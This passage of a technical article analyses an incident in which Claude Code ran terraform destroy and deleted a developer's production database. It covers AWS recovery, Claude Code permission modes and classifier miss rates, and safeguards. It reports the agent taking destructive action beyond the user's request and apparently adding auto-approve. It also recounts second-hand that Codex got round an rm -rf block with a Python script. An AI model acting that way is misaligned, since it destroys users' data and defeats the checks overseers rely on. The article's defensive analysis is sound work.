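The command is `apply` because `destroy` doesn't accept a saved plan, as HashiCorp notes. Previewing with `plan -destroy` and then running `terraform destroy` is less safe, because Terraform makes a new plan the second time and the state file may have changed in between. The commenter yearolinuxdsktp would never trust an automated process to run `apply` on production, except possibly to apply a plan that someone had already examined.

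A saved plan would also have exposed the swap if Claude had unpacked the archive after making the plan. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform stores the lineage and serial in the plan file and requires both to match the current state when the user applies the plan. If the lineage differs, Terraform stops with the message "Saved plan does not match the given state". But a plan made after the swap would match the production state and Terraform would carry it out, so someone has to compare the identifiers before applying it.

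The plan won't include duplicates that are missing from the state file, for example because the interrupted run never recorded them. Deleting those requires the AWS CLI and the same check of each identifier against production. If a deletion fails, the user can look for whatever depends on the resource or leave it until the next day, since an unused load balancer costs some money but there was no need to remove it at 11 PM.

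When the cleanup is finished, `terraform state list` should print nothing. The plan file should also be deleted, because HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that it can contain sensitive data in readable form. After that, it is safe to move the production state file to S3.

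## Deciding what the agent may run by itself

Three checks could have stopped `terraform destroy` from deleting the production database. Claude Code can ask the user for approval before it runs a command, Terraform asks for a typed "yes" before it makes changes, and Amazon checks whether the credentials used for each request permit it. On 26 February, Claude Code's approval prompts were off, the command included an option that skips Terraform's prompt, and the credentials permitted the deletion.

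### The three gates on 26 February

| Gate | What it does when it works | That night | Where this comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's permission request | Shows the command and waits | Off, in skip-permissions mode | The Rootly interview |
| Terraform's request for a "yes" | Lists every resource it will delete and waits | Bypassed with auto-approve | The timeline in the March post |
| Amazon's check of the credentials | Refuses anything the credentials don't cover | Allowed the deletion | The list of what was gone |

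Grigorev must have turned off Claude Code's approval requests himself, because a month later Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) still described a default under which every file write and shell command needed approval. The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option removes these requests by turning on a mode called `bypassPermissions`. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, but Grigorev was using it on a laptop that could reach production. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode.

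The evidence that auto-approve was on is one line in the post, where Grigorev blames "a Terraform auto-approve command" for the deletion. He doesn't say who added the option, but Claude was writing the commands, so Claude probably added it. With the option on, Terraform still prints the list of what it will delete, but it goes ahead without waiting for approval.

Terraform's confirmation prompt is a weak safeguard when an agent is running the commands. In dsr12's Hacker News thread, stackskipton argued that `apply` is not destructive without a human unless someone passes auto-approve. The former Amazon employee otterley replied that agents can answer confirmation prompts themselves. The prompt protects the database only if a person has to answer it, for example when that person runs Terraform in their own terminal.

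Neither of Grigorev's accounts of the incident describes the credentials Claude used, though some retellings say it had "admin rights". His accounts show that the credentials could create resources and delete everything the platform ran on. An administrator's credentials would allow that, but so would credentials limited to the Amazon services the platform used.

Another commenter, UltraSane, wrote that the user account Grigorev was working under "should NOT have had delete permissions". Withholding all delete permissions is difficult for someone who deploys with Terraform, because Terraform has to make some changes by deleting a resource and creating a replacement. Withholding only the permission to delete the database would have been easier, and Grigorev had no reason to delete it that evening.

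### Claude Code's permission modes now

Anthropic has changed the settings a good deal since February. The modes differ in what Claude may do without asking, and the last column applies the current rules to Claude's command:

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to `terraform destroy` |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files, common file commands | Claude Code asks the user |
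| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands that pass a check | The user or the classifier reviews it |
| Auto | Everything that passes a check by a second model | The classifier blocks it unless the user clearly asked for it |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance | Claude Code denies it |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | It runs |

Bypass mode has a few exceptions. For example, Claude Code still stops before it deletes the user's home directory, unless the user has turned that check off too. The mode has no built-in exception for deleting a production system with Terraform.

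Users can add one. Permission rules allow a command, require a question, or deny it, and Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. Deny and ask rules also work in bypass mode. This example is for someone who wants to be asked before any `apply` and never wants the agent to run `destroy`:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask":  ["Bash(terraform apply *)"],
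    "deny": ["Bash(terraform destroy *)"]
  }
}
```

With these lines in his settings, Grigorev could have kept skip-permissions mode for everything else, assuming the February version handled the rules the same way. Claude Code would have paused before the first `apply` and refused the `destroy`.

The rules match the text of a command, and the same program can be started by commands that a rule doesn't match, so Anthropic warns that a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Rules can also block too much. Claude was using the AWS CLI both to look at resources and to delete them. A deny rule for all `aws` commands would have stopped both, and an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule.

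A written instruction is weaker than either kind of rule because, as Anthropic notes, it affects what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code permits. Grigorev remembers giving an instruction to leave production alone, but in skip-permissions mode, nothing outside the model enforced it.

**Plan mode** makes Claude explore and propose changes before carrying them out. It is unrelated to `terraform plan`, though the two work well together. Two Hacker News commenters recommended making plan mode the default, and one of them, sobjornstad, added that clearing a conversation did not turn it back on. Plan mode would not have helped Grigorev much if combined with skip-permissions mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, in a terminal session where bypass mode is available, Claude is still told to plan without editing, but Claude Code doesn't block an edit or command that Claude attempts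 anyway.

**The sandbox** uses the operating system to limit which files a command can change and which internet addresses it can reach. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* says these limits also apply to any program the command starts, including Terraform. By default, a command can write only to the project folder and a few other places. Anthropic says that the first time a command needs a new internet domain, Claude Code prompts the user for approval or, in auto mode, has the classifier review the request.

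These defaults protect against a different kind of accident. Claude unpacked the archive inside the project folder, where the sandbox allows writing. Terraform has to contact Amazon to make a plan, and once the user approves Amazon's addresses, `destroy` can use them too. Sandboxed commands can normally read most of the computer, including the folder where Amazon's tools keep their credentials, but the user can hide chosen folders with the `denyRead` setting. Anthropic recommends combining the sandbox with limits on the cloud credentials.

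### How auto mode screens commands

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March, almost four weeks after the deletion, so Grigorev could not have used it. It became the default for most individual and team subscriptions in August and is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick check that lets through whatever looks safe and sends anything it flags to a slower check, in which the model reasons before it decides. If the classifier blocks a command, Claude gets the reason and looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

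The classifier now blocks `terraform destroy` by default, along with any `apply` that would destroy resources. The user can lift the block by asking for the action, but a vague request is not enough. In Anthropic's example, Claude may overwrite the code's shared history if the user directly asks it to, but not if the user just says "clean up the repo". By the same reasoning, Grigorev's request to remove the duplicates would not have authorised Claude to run `destroy` on the whole project.

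Auto mode also treats limits that the user states in conversation as reasons to block an action. If Grigorev did tell Claude to show him the list first, the classifier should have held back deletions until he lifted that condition, even if Claude thought it had met the condition. Such a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

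Other parts of the evening would have been harder for the classifier to catch. It reads the user's messages and Claude's commands but not the output of those commands, partly so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence it. The hundred new resources that alarmed Grigorev were listed in the output of `terraform plan`. The classifier would have received only his request to deploy a website and Claude's `apply` command. It might also have allowed the unpacking, because auto mode permits ordinary file operations in the project folder. There is a rule against destroying files that existed before the session, but Terraform had probably created the laptop's state file that same evening.

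*Shall We Approve?* (2026), one of two recent studies of this weakness, includes a case in which auto mode allowed a database update that the user had requested, although the command also dropped three tables. When the researchers gave the approving model a short report of what the command had done in a sandbox, it blocked the command because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update. The reports raised the cost per task from $0.017 to about $0.019. A deletion in Amazon's cloud is harder to rehearse in a sandbox, but `terraform plan -destroy` provides much the same information.

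The other study, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), tested the checkers in Claude Code and two competing agents on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. In each task, the agent was allowed to touch only a definite set of targets, much as Grigorev wanted Claude to delete only the duplicates. The checkers did better when given an explicit statement of what the user had authorised. This favours an instruction like "delete `vpc-COPY01` and `lb-COPY02`" over "delete the duplicates".

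### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested its classifier on three sets of actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real ones from Anthropic employees' sessions. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, which is the set most relevant to Grigorev's case.

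That is about nine misses, so the true rate could easily be as low as 10% or as high as 30%. The test also used an older model, Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Code now normally uses Sonnet 5 for these checks. Anthropic found that in the misses, the classifier usually recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. An offhand "Let's nuke it", if Grigorev typed it, could cause this mistake.

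The deletion closely fits one of several causes of dangerous actions that Anthropic describes. In these "honest mistakes", the agent misjudges how much an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The classifier is meant to catch such mistakes, but Anthropic says it does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August announcement repeats this advice for changes to production.

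### Would more questions have helped?

Leaving the permission requests on might not have prevented the deletion. Grigorev let the `destroy` proposal pass, and the standard request would have given him little more information. It shows a short description, the text of the command and a choice of answers, but doesn't list the resources to be deleted.

Earlier requests for approval could have done more to prevent the deletion. If Claude Code had waited for an answer before running the first `apply`, Grigorev would have had time to think about the hundred resources. This was probably the best chance that evening, because without that `apply` there would have been no duplicates to remove.

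A permission request before Claude unpacked the archive might also have helped. Grigorev told Rootly that he would never have unpacked his production state into the working folder and then run `destroy` by hand, because he knows exactly what that does. The request would have shown him the first of those two steps. He might not have read it carefully, though, since he thought the cleanup was over and had just told Claude to use the archive.

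By then he would also have answered many requests, because Claude was deleting resources one at a time and each command could have required another approval. Anthropic reports in its engineering article that users accept 93% of permission requests, and in its August article that they accept 97%. These high rates don't prove carelessness on their own, because most requests are for harmless commands. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to one command, although they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

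Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

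The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own data at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than Grigorev did. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the article announces that auto mode will become the default. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, since the testers had equally little to lose at the start. The commands in the study were clearly dangerous, whereas `terraform destroy` looked to Grigorev like a sensible way to finish a cleanup.

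Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

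There is similar evidence about code. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether", though that is one person's impression. Nolan also cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, in which nearly 30% of senior developers said fixing AI output took up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. Careful checking takes time, and senior developers, who are best able to do it, seem to notice this most.

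The Hacker News commenters disagreed about whether anyone really checks everything an agent does as closely as their own work. gneray didn't believe people who claimed to, and plqbfbv answered that he did. He gives his agent broad permissions but very specific instructions about deletions, works in small steps, and would never have let it run `terraform destroy`. He relies more on deciding beforehand which few actions need close attention than on paying constant attention.

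Extra approval requests would have helped Grigorev only if there were few enough for him to read and they contained the information he needed. A single stop before `apply`, with the plan on the screen, would meet both conditions. If he had to approve fifty individual deletions before a request for `destroy`, there would be too many requests for him to read.

### Grigorev's two answers

Grigorev first responded by stopping the agent from using Terraform. In the March post, he writes that he has disabled all of Claude Code's permissions for this work, so it cannot run commands or write files. He reviews every plan and runs the commands himself, including the destructive ones.

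Several commenters wanted the same rule, and bigstrat2003 said nobody should let a language model touch Terraform's command line under any circumstances. Another commenter, otterley, had no objection to an agent running `plan`, which destroys nothing, as long as a person checks the result before `apply`. That seems better because the agent can then investigate why a plan is wrong, which Claude did correctly when it told Grigorev that Terraform had no record of his infrastructure.

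The March rule would have prevented the deletion if Grigorev had followed it that night. But it only works if he keeps following it, and he told Rootly that he doesn't want to go back to doing everything by hand because AI saves so much time. He didn't mention the rule when Rootly asked what guardrails he had put in place, so it is unclear whether he still follows it.

In the interview he argues instead that blocking particular commands is not enough, because a capable agent may find another way to reach the same result. He says the agent should have no access to the production database, so that the most it can damage is a development system. He admits that he hasn't done this himself, since he kept everything in one Amazon account.

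He is right about the order of importance. Even a simple deny rule would probably have stopped the `destroy` on 26 February, because Claude was not trying to get around anything. But it had already changed methods once that evening when it had trouble with the AWS CLI, and an agent may do the same when a command is blocked, without any bad intention. Limits on the credentials apply to every method, because Amazon checks the request and not the command that produced it.

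### Read-only credentials for planning

A solo developer can get most of this protection without a second Amazon account by creating two sets of credentials in the existing account and giving the agent only the read-only set. Hacker News user kami23 made a similar suggestion, which was to keep production data and its backups on two different access keys.

The planning credentials can use `ReadOnlyAccess`, a set of permissions that AWS maintains. The applying credentials can create, change and delete the project's resources. If the developer never intends to delete the database through Terraform, they can leave out the permission to delete it.

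Both sets must not be within the agent's reach. If they are in the same folder on the laptop, Claude Code can use either one. A simple solution is to run Claude Code in a container that holds the project's files and the planning credentials, and to keep the applying credentials outside it. With the state file in S3, the agent can then check which credentials it has and make a plan:

```
aws sts get-caller-identity
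terraform plan -lock=false
```

The first command should print the name of the read-only identity. The second needs `-lock=false` because Terraform locks the state by writing a small file to the S3 bucket, and these credentials don't allow writes. Skipping the lock is safe here because nobody will apply the plan.

When the plan looks right, the developer reads the changes that the agent made to the configuration files. Then they open a terminal outside the container, with the applying credentials, and make a new plan:

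```
terraform plan -out=change.tfplan
terraform show change.tfplan
terraform apply change.tfplan
```

The developer types these commands and reads the output of the second before running the third.

On 26 February, Claude would have got the same plan to create a hundred resources under this arrangement, but Amazon would have refused to create them. Grigorev could have taken as long as he wanted to think about that number. If some duplicates had existed anyway, and Claude had unpacked the production state file and run `terraform destroy -auto-approve`, Amazon would have rejected Terraform's deletion requests, even in skip-permissions mode.

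Deleting real duplicates would take a little longer because Grigorev would have to run the deletions himself. Claude could still compare the two state files and list the duplicates' identifiers.

Read-only credentials don't make the data private or completely safe. They let the agent read the state file, which may contain the database password. Anyone with that password and access to the private network can change the student records without any AWS permissions. The bastion host provides that access, so its key belongs outside the container too.

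AWS doesn't charge for the extra credentials. Setting them up takes perhaps an hour, and afterwards someone has to switch to another terminal whenever something has to change in production. That is little extra work for a course platform whose infrastructure changes now and then. The agent can still do most of the work that saves time, which is writing the configuration, running plans and explaining what they would change.

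## Getting the deleted database back

Grigorev got his data back because Amazon's support staff could see a copy of the database that he couldn't. AWS tells customers that such copies are permanently deleted, so the recovery is hard to explain.

### From the empty console to the restored database

Grigorev checked the list of snapshots in the RDS console twice for the 2 AM backup he wanted to restore, but found nothing. The RDS event log had an entry for the backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on it. He couldn't tell whether the backup no longer existed or the console wasn't showing it.

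Grigorev wrote to a contact at AWS but didn't expect an answer that late. His two accounts differ on what he did next. In the post, he says he opened a support ticket, noticed that a paid plan offered a one-hour response for production incidents, upgraded, and opened a second ticket with the details. He told Rootly that before upgrading he couldn't open a technical ticket at all, only something close to a sales enquiry. Both could be true if his first ticket wasn't technical. Support answered the technical ticket in about 40 minutes.

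AWS confirmed that it had received a request to delete the database and every snapshot, and had carried it out. But its support staff had found a snapshot on their side. Grigorev told them he couldn't see it in his console, and they suggested a call.

The call lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The engineer tried some recovery steps and then escalated the case while Grigorev stayed on the line. Eventually AWS said it needed more time. Grigorev had meanwhile created an empty database for the restored data, but he didn't need it because RDS restores a snapshot by creating a new database, according to AWS's instructions for accidental deletions.

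The next evening AWS emailed him that the snapshot was ready, and it appeared in his console. He then built the database from it with Terraform, which has a setting for this. Here it is with invented names:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "courses" {
  engine              = "postgres"
  instance_class      = "db.t3.micro"
  snapshot_identifier = "example-restored-snapshot"
}
```

Once the platform was working, he turned on backups for the new database and deleted the empty one, taking care not to confuse the two.

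Grigorev spent most of the outage waiting for AWS's internal team, which needed about 20 hours after the call. The support upgrade got him a quick first reply from someone who could look for the snapshot, but it didn't include a deadline for getting the data back.

### What RDS deletes along with a database

RDS treats a backup differently depending on how it came about:

| Copy | Who makes it | What happens when someone deletes the database |
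|---|---|---|
| Automated backup | RDS, on a schedule | RDS deletes it unless the user chose to keep it |
| Automated backup in a second Amazon region | RDS, if the user set up replication | It stays |
| Manual snapshot | The user | It stays until the user deletes it |
| Final snapshot | RDS, just before the deletion, unless the user skips it | It stays until the user deletes it |

If the user keeps the automated backups, they expire on their usual schedule. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* strongly suggests taking a final snapshot as well, because the snapshot doesn't expire.

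When a program asks Amazon to delete an RDS database, Amazon by default deletes the automated backups immediately and makes a final snapshot, according to *DeleteDBInstance*, AWS's reference for the request. The program has to either name the final snapshot or explicitly skip it.

Terraform's database resource also deletes automated backups by default, according to OpenFabr's edition of its documentation. Amazon requires a name for a final snapshot. FixGraph's *Fix Terraform RDS DB Instance Deletion Issue by Updating Configuration* includes an old bug report from a user who could not delete a database because Terraform stopped with an error about a missing snapshot name.

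On 26 February `terraform destroy` ran to the end, so Grigorev's configuration probably did one or the other. No final snapshot showed up in his console, which suggests that it contained this line:

```
skip_final_snapshot = true
```

This is an inference, since he doesn't mention the setting in either account. If it is right, Terraform's request had the same effect as this command:

```
aws rds delete-db-instance \
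  --db-instance-identifier example-courses \
  --skip-final-snapshot \
  --delete-automated-backups
```

That fits what AWS support told him about a request to delete everything. Someone deleting a database by hand in Amazon's console sees both options and has to type "delete me". With Terraform, someone may have made the choice about snapshots years earlier, in a line of configuration.

In dsr12's Hacker News thread, the former Amazon employee otterley first blamed Terraform for the loss of the automated backups, then corrected this after finding that RDS deletes them with the database by default. In the other thread, renewiltord assumed that Grigorev had listed his snapshots in the same Terraform state as the database. But RDS would have deleted the automated backups even if Terraform had no record of them.

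Grigorev told Rootly he didn't know who had decided it was a good idea to delete a database's automated backups along with it by default. In *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, an engineer at the software company GitLab calls this a surprising default that would hurt users "in the worst way at the worst time". The default avoids the cost of keeping backups and suits customers who want their data gone. But those customers could ask for the backups to be deleted, and a customer who deletes a database by accident can't change the setting afterwards.

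### How a deleted snapshot could come back

AWS warns in its API reference that deleted automated backups "can't be recovered", and repeats the warning on the user guide page *Deleting a DB instance*. On the same page, it advises anyone who has deleted a database unintentionally to contact support immediately, because "Recovery might be possible for up to six days after the deletion request."

That sentence was in the guide by June 2026, but it is unclear whether it was there in February. The edition of AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* for Amazon's Chinese regions lacks it and words a rule about final snapshots differently. That edition may be an older text, but this doesn't show when AWS added the sentence. Grigorev contacted support within about an hour, so he did what the guide now recommends.

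The two statements are compatible if the warning describes what customers can do for themselves and the six days describe how long AWS may still be able to help. In dsr12's thread, the commenter yibers explained that providers commonly "soft delete" data, hiding it at first and erasing it later, usually after 30 days. Grigorev's description to Rootly matches this. He said AWS keeps the backup on its side after the customer deletes it, and that AWS took 24 hours to make it visible in his account.

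otterley found this hard to believe. In many years at AWS and as a customer, otterley had almost never seen the company recover deleted customer data. This was deliberate, because AWS wants to assure customers that data they delete is really gone. otterley compared Grigorev's luck to winning the lottery and also found it a little concerning. A more ordinary explanation then occurred to otterley, which was that RDS had made a final snapshot during the deletion, as it does by default, and support had only helped Grigorev find it.

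A good deal of evidence counts against that explanation. The default only works if someone has supplied a name for the final snapshot, so Grigorev's configuration would have needed a line naming it. The snapshot would also have been easy to find. In its instructions for recovering RDS data, the UK's Ministry of Justice tells staff to look for the final snapshot in the console, where it is listed as a manual snapshot. Grigorev looked twice, and Claude also reported finding no snapshots.

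AWS most likely reversed the deletion of an automated backup, probably the one from 2 AM, though Grigorev doesn't give the snapshot's name or creation time. If he had only overlooked the snapshot or selected the wrong region, the support engineers could have told him so in minutes. Instead, they said that all his snapshots were deleted, and an internal team worked on the case until the next evening.

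Other customers have had mixed results. One who had deleted a database by mistake posted a question, *Deleted RDS Database and Snapshot*, on AWS re:Post, Amazon's help forum. As in Grigorev's case, the support agent could see a snapshot that the customer could not. The customer doesn't say how it ended.

AWS re:Post's *Accidentally destroyed prod RDS via mis-configured Terraform* describes another customer who deleted a production database with `terraform apply -auto-approve`. The only surviving copy was a four-month-old manual snapshot, and one reply stated that AWS holds no hidden backups. This is weak evidence against soft deletion, because the customer had turned off automated backups and skipped the final snapshot, so AWS had no recent backup to restore. The customer had also not yet opened a support ticket.

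A first refusal from support may not be final. AWS representatives told the developer Abdelkader Boudih that ten years of his data had been "terminated", but he later got it back with one employee's help, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS user's data returned*. His dispute was with AWS itself and didn't involve a mistaken Terraform command, so it is little evidence of how RDS handles deleted snapshots. When another commenter asked whether AWS keeps shadow backups that it can restore, otterley answered, "Don't count on it." That is still good advice, since AWS says only that recovery "might be possible".

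### Downtime and missing submissions

Engineers commonly describe a recovery by its recovery time, which is how long the system takes to come back, and its recovery point, which is how recent the restored data is. The commenter hobs brought up both measures in the thread on frontpage.

By Grigorev's timeline, the database was deleted at 11 PM on Thursday and recovery took about 23 hours. If AWS restored that day's 2 AM backup, and both times are in the same time zone, anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion would be missing. Together with the outage, that would leave a gap of about 44 hours in the data, just before a homework deadline.

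Neither account establishes whether any submissions were lost. Grigorev writes that all homework assignments were visible, but they could be visible even if Thursday's submissions were missing. His row count can't show a loss without a count from before the deletion. If otterley was right about a final snapshot, almost nothing would be missing, because RDS would have made that snapshot at about 11 PM. The time of the newest submission in the restored database would show how much was missing and help identify the snapshot.

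Students who lost an answer had at least a day to submit it again before the deadline. But someone who had handed in homework on Thursday morning might not have thought to check.

Both numbers would have been much smaller if Terraform had kept the automated backups. These include transaction logs, which record changes after the nightly snapshot, so the user can restore the database to a chosen moment. In the sample request in AWS's API reference, the latest moment available is about four minutes before the deletion. Grigorev could also have restored the data without waiting for AWS. He later set up a nightly test that builds a database from the latest automated backup and takes 20 to 30 minutes.

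### The first hour after a deletion

Someone who has just lost a database should first stop the agent and any automatic deployments. An agent trying to repair the damage may run `terraform apply` and create an empty database with the old name, which is easy to mistake for the real one. Saving the agent's session log and a copy of every state file before anything overwrites them also helps.

The next step is to look for surviving copies. In AWS re:Post's *RDS was gone with all the database*, the first suggestion is to check that the console is set to the right region, which is a common mistake. These commands name the region explicitly:

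```
aws rds describe-db-snapshots --region eu-west-1
aws rds describe-db-instance-automated-backups --region eu-west-1
```

The first lists snapshots, including any final snapshot, and the second lists automated backups, including those RDS kept after a deletion. The console shows these retained backups under "Automated backups", on the "Retained" tab. If the user had set up replication, they also need to run the same search in the second region. If they find a usable copy, they can restore it right away without help from support.

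If nothing turns up, Amazon's activity log, CloudTrail, can show what the deletion request contained. It covers the last 90 days:

```
aws cloudtrail lookup-events --region eu-west-1 \
  --lookup-attributes AttributeKey=EventName,AttributeValue=DeleteDBInstance
```

The entry should show whether the request skipped the final snapshot or named one, and therefore whether there is a snapshot to look for. It also shows who made the request and from where. If nobody recognises the request, the deletion may be an attack. In that case, Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deleted* recommends checking whether someone changed permissions or turned off deletion protection shortly beforehand.

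None of this should delay the support ticket, because AWS may be able to help for only six days and doesn't promise to. The ticket should include the database's identifier and region, and the times of the deletion and the last known backup. The customer should also ask whether AWS can still see a snapshot that the customer can't.

By Grigorev's account, a technical ticket requires a paid plan. AWS gives these starting prices and response times for critical cases:

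| Plan | Starting price per month | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Free | No technical tickets, by Grigorev's account |
| Business Support+ | $29 | 30 minutes |
| Enterprise Support | $5,000 | 15 minutes |
| Unified Operations | $50,000 | 5 minutes |

Business Support+ is the sensible choice for a small project. Enterprise Support would have saved Grigorev perhaps 15 minutes on a recovery that took most of a day.

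Under the older Business plan, AWS promised a response within an hour and charged 10% of the first tier of spending, according to the consultancy Redress Compliance. Both figures match what Grigorev describes, so he may have bought that plan rather than Business Support+. Existing subscribers can keep the Business plan only until AWS retires it on 1 January 2027.

While AWS works on the case, the customer can rebuild the network and servers, as Grigorev did. He also simplified his load balancers, and the commenter groby_b mocked him for doing it then. The change probably didn't delay anything, since he was still waiting for the data, but a redesign adds new things that can go wrong when the data comes back. The time is better spent telling the site's users what happened and collecting whatever could help reconstruct recent records, such as confirmation emails.

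When the database is back, it is worth making a manual snapshot before anyone changes it, and then checking how recent the data is. With invented table and column names, the query could be:

```
SELECT count(*), max(submitted_at) FROM submissions;
```

If the newest submission is from shortly before 2 AM on Thursday, students need to know to resubmit anything they sent after that.

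## Protecting the database and its backups from a single command

Grigorev concluded that his database had been too easy to delete. While Amazon was still working on the snapshot, he began adding safeguards so that, as he puts it in the March post, a single `destroy` command could never wipe everything again. Some safeguards block deletion, and others preserve a usable copy if the data is deleted anyway.

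### A line that makes Terraform refuse

Terraform has a safeguard of its own, `prevent_destroy`, which goes into the configuration of the resource it protects:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "courses" {
  engine         = "postgres"
  instance_class = "db.t3.micro"

  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
  }
}
```

With this line in place, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy the database, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*. It rejects the whole plan, so it doesn't destroy the other resources either. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource lifecycle*, the user adds the line to a server and runs `terraform destroy`. Terraform stops with the error "Instance cannot be destroyed" and also keeps the project's firewall rules, which don't have the line.

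This line would have prevented the outage on 26 February if Grigorev had added it beforehand. It only works if it is in the configuration that Terraform reads, and it almost certainly would have been. The plan for a hundred resources shows that the configuration on the new laptop still described the whole course platform, and the archive from the old computer contained the entire Terraform folder. Auto-approve would have made no difference, because it only skips the confirmation, and Terraform would have stopped before that step.

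`prevent_destroy` also protects against a careless `apply`. The AWS re:Post customer who lost a production database through `terraform apply -auto-approve` hadn't set it on any resource. The plan listed two resources to destroy, including the database, so setting `prevent_destroy` on the database would have stopped it.

Terraform doesn't record the protection rule in the state file, so if someone removes the database's whole block from the configuration, the rule goes with it and the next `apply` deletes the database. The rule also has no effect outside Terraform. Earlier that evening, Claude was deleting resources with the AWS CLI, which doesn't read Terraform's configuration.

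A bigger worry with an agent is that the error message includes instructions for getting past it. The options are to disable `prevent_destroy` or to use `-target` to leave the resource out of the plan. The message also gives the resource's label but not its identifier. If the interrupted `apply` had created a second database, that duplicate would have had the same label and the same protective line, so an error about `aws_db_instance.courses` would have looked like an ordinary obstacle to the cleanup. Claude or Grigorev could have removed the line to continue the cleanup and then deleted the live database. The safe response to this error is to compare identifiers before changing anything.

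HashiCorp recommends using `prevent_destroy` sparingly, because it also blocks legitimate changes that require Terraform to replace the resource, but gives databases as an example of where to use it. The setting accepts only a fixed value, not a variable, so people who use a ready-made module (a package of Terraform configuration) can't switch it on from outside. According to one reply on AWS re:Post, they have to maintain their own copy of the module instead. Grigorev has since added the setting to his database.

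### A setting that makes Amazon refuse

Amazon's safeguard is deletion protection. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) announced that, with the setting on, "the database cannot be deleted by any user". In Terraform it takes one line, `deletion_protection = true`, followed by an `apply`. For an existing database, the AWS CLI can do the same:

```
aws rds modify-db-instance \
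  --db-instance-identifier example-courses \
  --deletion-protection
```

The default depends on how someone creates the database:

| How the database is created | Deletion protection by default |
|---|---|
| In Amazon's web console | On |
| By a program's request to Amazon | Off |
| With Terraform | Off |
| From a snapshot, by a program's request | Off |

In 2018, the AWS console turned on deletion protection only for users who picked the "production" option. AWS now describes it as on by default for any RDS database created in the console. It is off by default for databases created by programs, according to AWS's *CreateDBInstance*, and for those created with Terraform, according to OpenFabr's *Resource*, a copy of the documentation for Terraform's database resource. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, managed his database with it, and the deletion succeeded, so the protection must have been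 off.

Deletion protection also needs attention after a restore. AWS's *RestoreDBInstanceFromDBSnapshot* lists it as off by default, so a database restored after an accidental deletion can be as easy to delete as before. Grigorev lists deletion protection among the things he set up during the day on 27 February, hours before Amazon returned his data, so he had presumably put the setting in the configuration he later used to build the restored database.

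Deletion protection would not have prevented the outage. Amazon would have rejected Terraform's request to delete the database, but many of the other deletions would have gone ahead. Terraform would not have undone them, just as it does not undo finished steps when an `apply` is interrupted. In *terraform destroy after rds creation throws the error*, Pradeep posted the output of an old Terraform version whose `destroy` failed at an RDS database. A group of database settings also survived because the database was still using it.

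Grigorev would probably have lost the application's containers, the load balancers and the bastion host, but kept the database and at least part of the private network around it. Students would still have found the site down at 11 PM. But he would only have needed to rebuild the servers, which he says went fairly quickly, and no submissions would have been missing.

`prevent_destroy` would have given the better result that night, but deletion protection covers more kinds of accident because it applies to requests from Terraform, the AWS CLI and the console. If Claude had picked the wrong identifier while deleting duplicates one at a time, deletion protection would have saved the data and `prevent_destroy` would not have helped. The two settings don't conflict, so there is little reason not to use both.

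Neither setting protects the contents of the database. Someone with the password can still connect and delete every row, or drop the `prod` database and leave the server running.

Turning deletion protection off takes one command and causes no outage:

```
aws rds modify-db-instance \
  --db-instance-identifier example-courses \
  --no-deletion-protection
```

Grigorev acknowledges that anyone can remove both protections from the command line, but says they add friction. Friction works well on a person who is about to make a mistake, but it may work less well on an agent in skip-permissions mode. Grigorev told Rootly about a Twitter post in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was blocked from using the file-deleting command `rm -rf` and wrote a Python script that deleted the files anyway. The anecdote is second-hand, and nobody can tell whether Claude would have stopped if Amazon had blocked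 the deletion.

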